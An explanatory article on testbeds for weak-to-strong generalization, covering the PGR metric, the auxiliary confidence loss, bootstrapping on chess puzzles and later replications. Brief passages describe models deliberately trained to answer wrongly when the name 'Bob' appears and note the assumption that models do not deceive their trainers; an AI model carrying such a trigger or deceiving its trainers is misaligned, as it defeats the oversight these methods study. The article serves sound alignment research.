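# Language benchmarks and chess puzzles as testbeds for alignment methods

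## Why checkable tasks stand in for ones that are hard to judge

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of it depends on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chat assistants, people compare a model's responses, and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they prefer. This works well as long as people can tell good responses from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) gives an example where they can't, in which an assistant writes a million lines of complicated code and nobody can reliably judge whether it does what the user asked or is safe to run. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) warned that this could happen fairly soon, since models were already writing vast amounts of code.

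Researchers have proposed various methods for supervising models in such situations, and they need to know which ones work. But if nobody can tell whether the code is safe, nobody can tell whether a method for picking out safe code has succeeded. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) argued more generally that experimenters have nothing to measure progress against on questions that human experts can't answer.

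Alignment methods are mostly meant for *open-ended* tasks, such as giving advice or acting as an agent, which have no single correct answer and whose results are hard to judge. Researchers therefore usually test the methods on a task with known answers, which they hide from the supervisor and use only to mark the result. A task used this way is called a *testbed*. Two popular testbeds are standard language-processing benchmarks and chess puzzles.

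### The parts of an experiment

The known correct answers are the *ground truth*. Burns and colleagues built their experiments around these answers in three steps, and later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has kept the steps almost unchanged.

1. A small language model trains on the ground truth for one half of a dataset. This is the *weak supervisor*, and it plays the part of a person who is out of their depth. It then answers the questions in the other half. Its answers, some of them wrong, are the *weak labels*.
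2. A larger and more capable model, the *strong student*, trains on the weak labels. It never sees the ground truth.
3. Another copy of the large model trains on the ground truth instead. Its score is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of what the large model can do when its training labels contain no mistakes.

The researchers then test all three models on the same new questions and grade their answers against the ground truth. The supervisor can also be a person, as in "sandwiching" experiments, where non-experts guide a model and experts grade the outcome.

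The answers are hard to keep hidden because researchers can see them even if the student model cannot. Burns and colleagues scored their students against the ground truth many times while improving their methods, so the methods could have become tailored to those particular questions. To reduce this risk, they kept GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of their language tasks out of development. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account behind Anthropic's 2026 article, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents do the research. They removed all training and test labels from the agents' workspace, and a remote server gave the agents only scores.

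### Performance gap recovered

A student's score means little by itself. Whether 75% is a good result depends on how well the supervisor did and how well the student could have done. Burns and colleagues combined the three scores into one figure, the *performance gap recovered* or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student gets 75%, and the strong ceiling is 90%. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 15/30 = 0.5, so the student has closed half the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling. A PGR of 0 means the student only matched its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have if every label had been correct. The PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor and above 1 when it beats the ceiling.

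The PGR becomes unreliable when the ceiling is close to the weak score. With a weak score of 60%, a ceiling of 62% and a student score of 61%, the PGR is again 0.5. If the ceiling is mismeasured as 61%, the PGR rises to 1, and if it is mismeasured as 59.5%, the PGR falls to −2. Errors of this size are common, since a score of 60% on a 1,000-question test has a standard error of about 1.5 points. With the original 30-point gap, a one-point error in the ceiling changes the PGR by less than 0.02.

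Mallen and colleagues ran into this problem. They trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tried to read the right answers from the models' internal activations. They scored each method by AUROC, which measures how well it separates true statements from false ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). On a dataset about who wrote which books, the floor and the ceiling were both 0.64 after rounding, and the methods' PGRs ranged from −23.80 to 5.38. On a dataset of product reviews, with a floor of 0.69 and a ceiling of 0.99, the same methods had PGRs between 0.28 and 0.93. Mallen and colleagues averaged the raw scores over all their models before taking the ratio, which reduces the noise but does not help when a dataset has no gap to recover. Wen and colleagues addressed the problem in advance by choosing a pair of models with a large gap between them.

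PGR can also make a method look better than it is when the strong model was already good at the task. The strong model's score before any training on the task is its *zero-shot baseline*. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a weak supervisor with about one billion parameters, which averaged 43.1% on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The student, a 13-billion-parameter model of the same family, scored 73.8% with no training on the task, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, and 81.2% after training on ground truth. By the formula above, the student trained on weak labels has a PGR of 31.6/38.1, or 0.83, but the untrained student would already have 0.81. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure from the student's zero-shot score, and on that scale the same training recovered 0.9 of 7.4 points, or 12%. A "share of the gap recovered" may therefore mean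 quite different things in different papers, and a PGR is hard to interpret without a zero-shot baseline next to it.

### Benchmark items and chess puzzles

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some broader ability. In its example, GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one.

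SciQ, a set of simple science questions, is typical of the benchmarks in alignment experiments. An item in its style might ask which gas plants take in for photosynthesis and offer carbon dioxide, oxygen, nitrogen and helium. Burns and colleagues split such items into question-and-answer pairs that a model has to classify as correct or incorrect, with "carbon dioxide" labelled 1 and "helium" labelled 0. They kept equal numbers of right and wrong pairs, so that guessing scores 50%. A computer can score thousands of these classifications in moments, and nobody disputes the answer key. But judging one short answer about photosynthesis has little in common with reviewing a million lines of code.

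A chess puzzle is a position together with the best sequence of moves from it. In an easy example that Burns and colleagues print, Black gives up the queen for a rook and delivers checkmate a move later. Their puzzles come from Lichess, a free chess website. Lichess' *New Puzzles are here!* describes how the site takes positions from games people have played there, analyses them with the chess program Stockfish, and keeps those with one clear solution. By October 2025 the collection held 5,423,662 puzzles. According to the Lichess dataset card, computing the initial set took the equivalent of more than 50 years on a single processor. Stockfish plays far better than any human, so chess, unlike science questions, offers ground truth on problems that most people, and sometimes all people, would get wrong.

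Puzzles also come with a measure of difficulty. Lichess treats every attempt as a rated game between the solver and the puzzle, so a solver gains rating points at the puzzle's expense by finding the solution and loses points to it by failing. A puzzle's rating rises when strong players fail to solve it and falls when beginners succeed, until it settles near the rating of players who solve it about half the time. Lichess uses the same rating system, Glicko-2, for games between people. Glicko-2 is based on the Elo system, under which a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven games, and adds an estimate of how uncertain each rating is. New puzzles have volatile ratings, but with three million attempts a day across the site, Lichess expected them to settle within days.

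The easy puzzle with the queen sacrifice is rated 695, and a hard one in the same paper is rated 2253. Burns and colleagues call the ratings a high-quality but imperfect measure of difficulty, for two reasons. A rating reflects the whole sequence of moves, while their models had to produce only the first. It also reflects what people find difficult, which may differ from what language models find difficult.

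### What a result on a testbed can support

The most modest claim a testbed can support is that some phenomenon exists. Burns and colleagues found that students trained on a weak supervisor's labels beat the supervisor in nearly every combination they tried, an effect they named *weak-to-strong generalization*. Before 2023 one could reasonably have expected such students to copy the supervisor's errors, but one sound demonstration is enough to refute the view that a student can't beat its supervisor. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives the standard conditions for a sound demonstration: the test items must be independent of the models, drawn independently from one population, and sufficient in number. When these hold, a score is a fair estimate of how the model would do on further items of the same kind.

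Claims that one method beats another need more care, because the methods have to start from the same models and use the same amount of data, and the difference between them has to be larger than the noise. Researchers often skip that last check, and in the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16.0% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Uzunoğlu and colleagues filtered weak labels by how trustworthy each one looked, then tested whether students trained on the filtered labels differed from students trained on ground truth. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable in five of eight settings, and the group trained on filtered labels did significantly better in one. Even a well-tested ranking applies only to the task it was tested on, and none of the methods in the 2023 paper helped in every setting.

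A testbed score alone, however precise, does not establish that a method will work on the real task, which is the claim that matters most to alignment. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that measurements support a wider inference only in combination with further assumptions, which researchers must state and support with evidence. Repeating the test does not replace this work because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically missing part of what it is supposed to measure.

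Results often fail to hold when the data changes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), an image-recognition study, the supervisor learned from one kind of picture and labelled another. For 11 of 19 types of image corruption, the student ended up worse than its supervisor, a negative PGR. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studied reward models, which predict which of two responses people will prefer. With the best method, students tested in their training domain exceeded the strong ceiling by an average of 0.11 points. In new domains, they fell 5.45 points short of a model trained there on correct labels. Only 0.23 of those points came from the weak supervision, since a model trained on correct labels in the original domain lost nearly as much when it moved. The method therefore added little error, but even a student that learned its training domain almost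 perfectly did worse outside it.

More direct evidence comes from trying the method in something close to its intended setting and checking the results by whatever means are available, such as having experts review a sample or waiting until outcomes are known. Such trials are uncommon. Bean and colleagues found that 31.2% of the papers they reviewed compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, and that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In one such trial, Wen and colleagues applied a method that had done well on a small-scale testbed to a production model, and the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

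### Making testbeds more like the real problem

In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues ask how to study "a problem that is not yet a problem". Their main advice is to make the experimental setup more analogous to the real one, so that its results don't rest on assumptions that will fail for more capable models. They also advise researchers to write down any differences that remain. They name two in their own work, one in how easily a student can imitate its supervisor and the other in what the student has already seen in pretraining.

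They also recommend listing the assumptions behind any plan to use the results. Their own list includes two that an experiment on science questions does not test, and that a single PGR therefore leaves out. The first is that a model fresh from pretraining has no long-term goals of its own and so does not deceive its trainers. The second is that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman, perhaps four orders of magnitude ahead of their supervisors in effective computing power.

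The appendix urges researchers to vary the assumptions that can be varied. A result that holds across different kinds of supervisor error, different tasks and different types of model is less likely to be an accident of one setup. The same reasoning applies to the choice of method. Burns and colleagues preferred finetuning to prompting partly because a prompt may work by getting the model to continue the kind of text people have written, which helps little if the desired answer is beyond what people write.

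They treat practical usefulness as a partial check. If methods from these testbeds never helped train current models, that would be a sign that the research was on the wrong track. But they think it is a common mistake to make the testbeds less like the future problem in order to get methods that are useful today.

The 2023 authors expected to have to revise the setup as models changed, and to recheck old findings. Two of them, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, later worked on the Anthropic study with Wen. That study kept the weak supervisor, the strong student and the PGR, but replaced the older benchmarks with judgements of chat responses, mathematical solutions and computer code. It also added test sets drawn from different sources than the training data. The team tried to keep models from solving the new tasks by recalling their pretraining data.

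## Language benchmarks labelled by a weaker model

The Anthropic team set aside older benchmarks, the 22 language datasets that Burns and colleagues used in 2023. Most consist of short questions, like those in SciQ. PIQA questions are about which of two methods would work for an everyday physical task, and Social IQa questions are about social situations. Four datasets from the ETHICS collection require moral judgements, such as whether someone's excuse is valid. Others involve judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a tweet is positive.

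All the models came from the GPT-4 family and shared the same general architecture and pretraining data. Pretraining the largest, GPT-4 itself, took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. They were *base models*, trained to predict text but not to act as chat assistants.

### Preparing the questions

The team turned every item in the 22 datasets into a yes/no question so that they could treat all the datasets alike. They split multiple-choice questions into question-and-answer pairs, with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, as with SciQ. In one dataset, which asks whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither, they merged the last two classes. If one class still made up more than 55% of a dataset, they dropped items from it at random until the classes were equal. They balanced the test sets too.

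One half of each dataset trained the supervisor, and the supervisor labelled the other half. All the pairs made from the same question or passage went into the same half. Otherwise the supervisor could have labelled "helium" as a wrong answer simply because it had trained on the same question paired with the right answer.

Burns and colleagues turned each text predictor into a classifier by replacing its last layer, which scores every possible next word, with one that has two outputs. They started the new layer from the weights for the words "0" and "1". Every model trained for two epochs (passes through its data), on 32 items at a time. The student could stop earlier, at the point where it agreed best with the weak labels on held-back items. This rule doesn't require ground truth, so it could also be used on tasks where nobody knows the answers.

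The weak labels were *soft*, meaning that each was a probability instead of a yes or no. A label of 0.3 means that the supervisor assigns the answer a 30% chance of being correct. Soft labels give the student more information than hard ones, since 0.45 and 0.02 would both round to "incorrect" but only 0.02 is a confident judgement. The supervisors' probabilities were also fairly well calibrated, so about 30% of the answers labelled 0.3 would be correct.

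The team tuned their settings only on the smaller models and on eight of the datasets, so the results for GPT-4 and the other 14 datasets are a fairer test. However, the graphs replace the datasets' names with numbers for confidentiality, so readers can't tell which results belong to which benchmark.

### Training directly on the weak labels

The simplest approach is *naive finetuning*, which trains the student on the weak labels without correcting for their errors. Students trained this way recovered more than 20% of the performance gap, even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had been trained with many orders of magnitude more computing power. The largest students often recovered more than 50%. These figures are medians across the datasets, and results on individual datasets varied widely.

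The PGR rose with the size of the supervisor, as expected, and also with the size of the student. It could easily have fallen as the student grew, because a larger model has more capacity to copy its supervisor's mistakes. The paper is less clear about the PGR when the student and supervisor differ most in size. Its introduction reports that GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor, but its detailed results give a median of about 25% for the largest student with the smallest supervisor.

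Burns and colleagues explain the effect as *elicitation*, meaning that the student already knows a good deal about science or grammar from pretraining, and it mainly learns from the weak labels which of that knowledge the task requires. In a side experiment that supports this explanation, they froze a base model and trained a linear classifier on its internal activations, using ground truth. The classifier averaged 72% on a subset of the datasets, against 82% for a model fully finetuned on ground truth. When they finetuned the model on weak labels first, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap. Training on partly wrong labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the model's activations.

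Elicitation is probably not the whole explanation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared three models on each item: the weak supervisor, the student it trained, and a copy of the strong model trained on ground truth. When the supervisor and the student are both right on an item that the copy gets wrong, the student may have learned something from the supervisor that the strong model lacked. On the training data, this complementary knowledge mattered at least as much as elicitation. On new questions, the student behaved more like the strong model trained on ground truth, although some of the supervisor's knowledge still carried over. The strong ceiling is therefore not a strict upper limit, since a supervisor that is weaker overall can still have knowledge the student lacks.

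### The auxiliary confidence loss

Naive finetuning rewards the student for agreeing with the supervisor, even where the supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues wanted the student to learn the intended task without copying the supervisor's mistakes. Their most successful method on these datasets gave the student's own predictions some weight during training.

Take a single item. Let *w* be the weak label and *p* the probability that the student gives to "correct". Training normally minimises the cross-entropy between them:

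CE(p, w) = −[w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)]

This quantity is smallest when p = w, so each training step pushes the student towards the weak label, with a strength proportional to w − p. Suppose the supervisor doubts an answer and labels it 0.3, while the student is fairly sure of it at 0.8. The push is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, which is strongly downwards and makes the student less accurate if it was right.

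The *auxiliary confidence loss* adds a second term. It first hardens the student's prediction into a plain yes or no, *h*, which is 1 if p is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. It then rewards the student for agreeing with this hardened version of itself:

L = (1 − α) CE(p, w) + α CE(p, h)

The weight α sets how much the student's own opinion counts. Cross-entropy is linear in its target (*w* and *h* appear in it only as multipliers), so the two terms combine into one:

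L = CE(p, (1 − α)w + αh)

The student trains on a blend of the weak label and its own hardened answer. In the example, if the student's prediction of 0.8 is above the threshold, it hardens to 1. With α = 0.75, the new target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The force on the student is now 0.825 − 0.8 = 0.025, so the student keeps its answer and becomes a little more confident.

At this weight, the target always falls on the same side of 0.5 as the student's hardened answer. If the answer hardens to 1, the target is at least 0.75 whatever the weak label, and if it hardens to 0, the target is at most 0.25. A student trained this way from the start would reinforce its own guesses about a task it had not yet learned. The weight therefore starts at zero and rises steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Halfway through the rise to 0.75,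 the target in the example is only about 0.56, and the weak label still pulls the student's prediction down.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the whole gap. It also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

The gains depended on a large gap between the two models. With smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning. It also had little effect or did harm on datasets where larger models score lower than smaller ones even when trained on ground-truth labels. In such cases the student's own predictions are unreliable, so reinforcing them can't be expected to help.

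Burns and colleagues also tried many other changes, most of which did not consistently beat naive finetuning. These included stronger regularization, averaging the model's weights over training, adding random noise to the labels, and having the student rephrase each question and answer both versions consistently. Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when label accuracy was very low, around 60%, but not when it reached 70% to 80%. The team did not fully tune each method, so the failures are weaker evidence than the successes.

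### Why the loss needs balanced classes

On yes/no questions, a student that hardens and reinforces its own answers could drift into saying "correct" to everything. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues set the hardening threshold separately for each batch, so that exactly half of the student's predictions fall above it. In a batch of 32, the 16 highest predictions harden to 1 and the other 16 to 0, so a prediction of 0.8 hardens to 1 only if it is in the top half.

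This rule relies on half of the answers being correct, which is true only because the team balanced the datasets. The rule made little difference for most model pairs and datasets, but it helped considerably in a few settings. Related confidence losses failed when the team left out the balancing or when one class was much more common than the other.

The researchers describe the balancing step as practical only for classification with a small number of classes. A request to plan someone's retirement has no short list of possible answers and no known share of correct ones. Asking a model whether a given plan is good or bad would restore the two classes, but nobody knows what share of the plans are good. If the true share were 10% and the loss assumed 50%, at least 40% of each batch would harden to the wrong answer. The researchers suggest estimating the share from the supervisor's labels when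 the classes are unbalanced, but on an open-ended task those labels may also give the wrong share.

Other losses only partly avoid the problem. The team tried one that multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the result, so that 0.3 and 0.8 give a target of 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. It requires no comparison within a batch, so it might suit models that write free text, but it did clearly worse than the main loss in early tests. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), which reused the 2023 recipe on SciQ and two sentiment datasets, instead adjusts its loss to the supervisor's confidence. With K classes, it defines confidence as 1 − H/log K, where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the supervisor spreads its probability over the classes. This confidence measure doesn't depend on how common each class is, but it still requires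 a fixed list of classes.

### Whether a prompt would do as well

If the student already knows the answers, prompting it may be enough to get them. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven of the datasets. For SciQ, the prompt told the model that it would see a science question and an answer, and that it should respond with 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not. They tried the prompt alone (*zero-shot*) and with five solved examples (*5-shot*).

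Both kinds of prompt did badly for most model sizes, but scores rose steeply with size. For the largest models, prompting with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as full finetuning on ground truth on many of the datasets. Scores fell when the five examples had weak labels instead, but for the largest students they still matched or beat naive finetuning. Finetuning with the confidence loss generally scored higher.

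Some readers took these results as grounds for a broader objection, that labels known to be unreliable might add nothing to ordinary instruction training, or might make things worse. Developers can already train a model to follow instructions on many tasks where people can judge the results. They could then tell a very capable model trained this way what they want on a task people can't judge. It would probably keep following instructions, since the alternative is that it learned a strange rule of obeying only when the task is easy enough to check. The objection assumes that the model isn't deceiving its trainers, but so does weak-to-strong training.

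Burns and colleagues accept that prompting gets much of the relevant knowledge out of their largest models fairly easily. But they argue that their testbed may overstate how well prompting would work on a future model, whose superhuman knowledge may not appear in any text. Questions much like those in SciQ were very probably in GPT-4's pretraining data. The team conjectures that such leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, because a prompt works best when it resembles text the model has often seen. They had not tested this and listed it as future work. Leakage has since become more blatant in at least some models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found base models that reproduce complete benchmark questions and their reference answers.

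Later results give the objection mixed support. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested students of several sizes from two open model families, OLMo2 and Qwen3. The scores below are averages over five multiple-choice benchmarks, three of them also in the 2023 set. The supervisor in each family was its smallest model, with no training on the task. These supervisors scored 43.1% (OLMo2) and 52.6% (Qwen3). The last column gives the share of the possible improvement over the untrained student that training on the weak labels achieved.

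| Student | Untrained | Weak labels | Ground truth | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 7 billion parameters | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 48% |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 12% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 86% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.6% | 76% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 77.3% | 83.8% | 85.2% | 82% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 87% |

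Training on weak labels improved every student, even though each was already far better than its supervisor. This is evidence against the objection that weak labels are useless to a model that can be prompted. However, the size of the improvement depended heavily on the model family, and the students were again base models, which are worse at following instructions than the models the objection is about.

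A fairer comparison would include a model with full assistant training. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared prompted commercial chat models with prompted base models and with models given correct labels or ordinary human labels. But chat models also depend on human supervision. The Llama 2 chat models, for example, learned from nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and about three million human preference judgements. The disagreement is therefore mainly about where to use human judgement. Weak-to-strong training collects unreliable labels on the hard task itself, while the prompting approach collects better labels on easier tasks and relies on the model to generalise from them.

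### A replication with open models

The GPT-4 family is private, so outsiders could not repeat the 2023 experiment exactly. EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, rebuilt it using Qwen1.5, with half a billion parameters, to supervise Llama 3, with eight billion. The team used the same 22 datasets, added two more, and tested SciQ both with and without its supporting passages, for a total of 25 tasks. They measured performance by AUROC instead of accuracy.

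The basic effect held on 21 of the 25 datasets, with the student beating its supervisor. The other four, OpenBookQA and three of the ETHICS datasets, were uninformative because the supervisor, the student and the strong ceiling all scored above 0.999. Such scores are suspiciously high for a model with half a billion parameters, and something in the format of the items may have given the answers away. The team left these four datasets out of its other comparisons.

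The confidence loss was less convincing. It beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. If each dataset were an independent coin toss, 16 or more wins would come up only about once in 75 tries. But two tests that also account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which suggests that many of the wins were small. This is consistent with the 2023 result. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on the original paper's graphs, and the confidence loss had made little difference there for models of that size.

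The team then tried several refinements, none of which helped consistently:

- The trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the strong model trained on the new labels. After two rounds, performance had not reliably improved.
- One alternative loss blended the weak label with the student's unhardened prediction. Another trained only on items the student was unsure about. Neither was convincingly better than cross-entropy.
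- Simple classifiers learned to predict the weak labels from Llama 3's internal activations. The team used them in place of the student, or to relabel its training data, or to remove the 10% of items where they disagreed most with the supervisor. All three did worse overall than ordinary training on weak labels, despite occasional wins.

EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks, which could explain why the refinements failed. If so, the failures reflect the datasets more than the refinements, and the same methods might do better on a task where plain training leaves more to recover. Results also varied so much between datasets that the team warns against assuming a student has generalized well without checking it against labels more reliable than the supervisor's.

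Later researchers still use the confidence loss as a standard baseline. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, for example, compares its method with naive finetuning, the confidence loss, and four other losses that blend or weigh the two models' predictions.

### How much room the benchmarks have left

The 22 datasets date from between 2013 and 2020, and models have improved a lot since then. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score close to its ceiling and their scores are too similar to tell the models apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation for 60 language benchmarks. They divided the difference between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the expected statistical error in that difference. If the result is R, their saturation index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the two models are tied and falls towards 0 as their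 scores spread out. A difference half as large as its expected error gives an index of 0.78.

On this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, with an index of at least 0.7. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several frontier models score above 90% on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and recent reports on models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 leave it out.

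Weak-to-strong experiments need a benchmark on which the supervisor scores well below the strong ceiling. A small enough supervisor can still provide that gap, even if the benchmark can't rank the best models. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) finetuned Qwen3 models of several sizes on ground-truth labels, including those for three of the 2023 datasets. In HellaSwag, the third in the table, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description. The models chose among all the options, so their scores are not directly comparable with the yes/no scores from 2023.

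| Dataset | 0.6 billion parameters, finetuned | 1.7 billion, finetuned | 8 billion, prompted only | 8 billion, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.7% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| PIQA | 77.8% | 85.0% | 86.5% | 91.2% |
| HellaSwag | 81.0% | 90.8% | 80.1% | 95.6% |

On HellaSwag and PIQA, the smallest model scores 13 to 15 points below the largest, which leaves enough room for a useful experiment. On SciQ, the gap is only 5.3 points, so a one-point error in the student's score would change the PGR by about 0.19. If the 1.7-billion-parameter model were the supervisor, the same error would change the PGR by more than 0.5.

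The same figures show that the strength of the prompting objection depends on the dataset. Prompting the largest model without any training recovers 85% of the gap between the smallest model and the ceiling on SciQ, 65% on PIQA, and none on HellaSwag, where the prompted model scores slightly below the small finetuned one. A study that used only SciQ or only HellaSwag would therefore overstate or understate how well prompting can replace weak supervision.

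These datasets can therefore still separate a very small model from a moderately large one, but they are of little use for testing whether a nearly frontier model can supervise a frontier one. Some newer work uses harder problems. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The weak model had 1.5 billion parameters and scored 51.3% on the 2024 problems after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The student had seven billion parameters and started at 56.7%.

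When the student imitated the weak model's step-by-step solutions word by word, its score fell to about 50%. Feng and colleagues then compared the weak model with its earlier version and trained the student only on the difference, favouring whatever reinforcement learning had made the weak model more likely to write. The student's score rose to 63.1%. The multiple-choice students in the earlier table also started out ahead of their supervisors, yet they gained from copying them. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice label affects only the final answer, while imitating a whole solution also teaches the student the weaker model's way of reasoning.

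## Chess puzzles labelled by a weaker model

A chess puzzle falls between a multiple-choice question and a full written solution, because the model has to write its own answer but the answer is only one move. Burns and colleagues used puzzles as the second testbed in their 2023 paper. Students again almost always beat their supervisors, but the students' results changed with model size in the opposite direction from those on the language benchmarks.

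Producing a move is harder than choosing yes or no, because a typical position has around 30 legal moves and usually only one solves the puzzle. A model can also write an illegal move. The weak labels contain less information too, because the supervisor gave only its most likely move and not a probability, so the labels don't distinguish confident answers from guesses. The confidence loss also can't be used unchanged, because moves don't fall into two classes of equal size.

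### One puzzle as the model saw it

The model's input for the easy puzzle with the queen sacrifice is a list of every move in the game so far. The list starts "1. d4 1... Nf6 2. Nf3 2... d5" and ends "21. Be3 21... b6 22. Rc1 22...". The correct continuation is "Qxc1+".

In this notation, a capital letter stands for a piece (N is a knight, Q the queen), and the letter and number after it name the square it moves to. An "x" marks a capture and a "+" marks a check. White has just moved a rook to c1, and Black's queen takes it. If White's bishop takes the queen, the bishop leaves the e-file, and Black's rook can move down that file to e1 for checkmate. The model gets no diagram of the board, so it has to track the pieces through 22 moves to work this out.

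The team drew 50,000 puzzles at random to train the supervisor, another 50,000 for the supervisor to label and the student to train on, and 5,000 for testing. Every model trained for five epochs, and only the first move of each solution counted.

The move list has the same format as the chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data, which were all between players rated 1800 or higher. Those players didn't always choose the best move, but the models still had a fair amount of chess knowledge from pretraining. The pretraining data may also have included some of the Lichess games that the puzzles were taken from.

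### How the results changed with model size

Naive finetuning gave a PGR close to zero with the smallest supervisors. The PGR was much higher with larger supervisors and could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size. But for any given supervisor, the PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on the language datasets it rose.

Larger models have a higher strong ceiling because they learn more from correct labels. But the scores of students trained on weak labels flattened out as the students grew, and may even have declined at the largest sizes. If the supervisor scores 20% and students of every size score 30%, PGR falls from 0.4 (10/25) for a student with a ceiling of 45% to 0.2 (10/50) for one with a ceiling of 70%.

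Training on labels from very weak supervisors left some large students below their zero-shot baseline, which rises with model size on the puzzles. PGR doesn't measure this decline. If the supervisor scores 20%, the untrained student 40%, the trained student 35% and the ceiling is 60%, the PGR is 15/40, or about 0.38, even though training lowered the student's score by five points.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

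PGR was high for small gaps and low for large ones, so Burns and colleagues tried to cross a large gap in several small steps. This method, called *bootstrapping*, is an old idea in alignment. People would first align a model only slightly more capable than themselves, then use it to align a more capable one, and so on. The experiment used four models of increasing size.

1. The smallest model trains on ground truth and labels 50,000 new puzzles.
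2. The second model trains on those labels and then labels a fresh set of 50,000.
3. The third model trains on the second model's labels and labels another fresh set.
4. The largest model trains on the third model's labels.

Only the first model trains on correct answers. The largest model trains on 50,000 puzzles with or without the intermediate steps, so any improvement from adding them has to come from better labels.

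Bootstrapping raised the PGR, especially for the larger students, and accuracy now kept rising with the size of the student. Some invented numbers show why small steps can help. Suppose the four models would score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% if each trained on correct labels. If a single jump from the smallest to the largest recovers 5% of the gap, the largest model scores 20 + 0.05 × 60 = 23%. If each small step recovers 40%, the scores are:

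- second model: 20 + 0.4 × (40 − 20) = 28%
- third model: 28 + 0.4 × (60 − 28) = 40.8%
- largest model: 40.8 + 0.4 × (80 − 40.8) = 56.5%

On the language datasets, larger students recovered more of the gap. If the single jump recovered 50% and each small step only 20%, the jump would give 50% and the chain 41%. (Both calculations assume that an intermediate student teaches as well as any other model with the same score, which may not be true.)

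This fits preliminary experiments on the other tasks, where bootstrapping brought only small improvements on the language datasets and none in reward modelling. In reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20% even when the two models were close in size, so there were no efficient small steps to chain together.

### The risk of relying on one testbed

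| | Language benchmarks | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| PGR as the student grows | Rises | Falls |
| Effect of bootstrapping | Small improvement | Large improvement |
| Most successful method | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping |

Researchers who used only the language benchmarks would have concluded that larger students get more out of a weak supervisor, which would be good news for anyone hoping to supervise models far more capable than people. If they had used only chess, they would have concluded the opposite and recommended different methods.

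It is hard to tell which trend would hold on an open-ended task, because nobody knows what causes the difference. Besides the subject matter, the two setups differ in the form of the answer, whether the labels include probabilities, the number of epochs, and whether the student could stop early. Someone would have to change these one at a time to find out which matter.

### Filtering the labels by trust

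The label-filtering study by Uzunoğlu and colleagues covers question answering, mathematics and chess. In all three, the team kept only the weak labels that were most likely to be correct. They chose these labels using the supervisor's internal activations rather than its confidence. Models are often confident when they are wrong, and Burns and colleagues had found that filtering by confidence helped only when the labels were very bad, on chess as on language.

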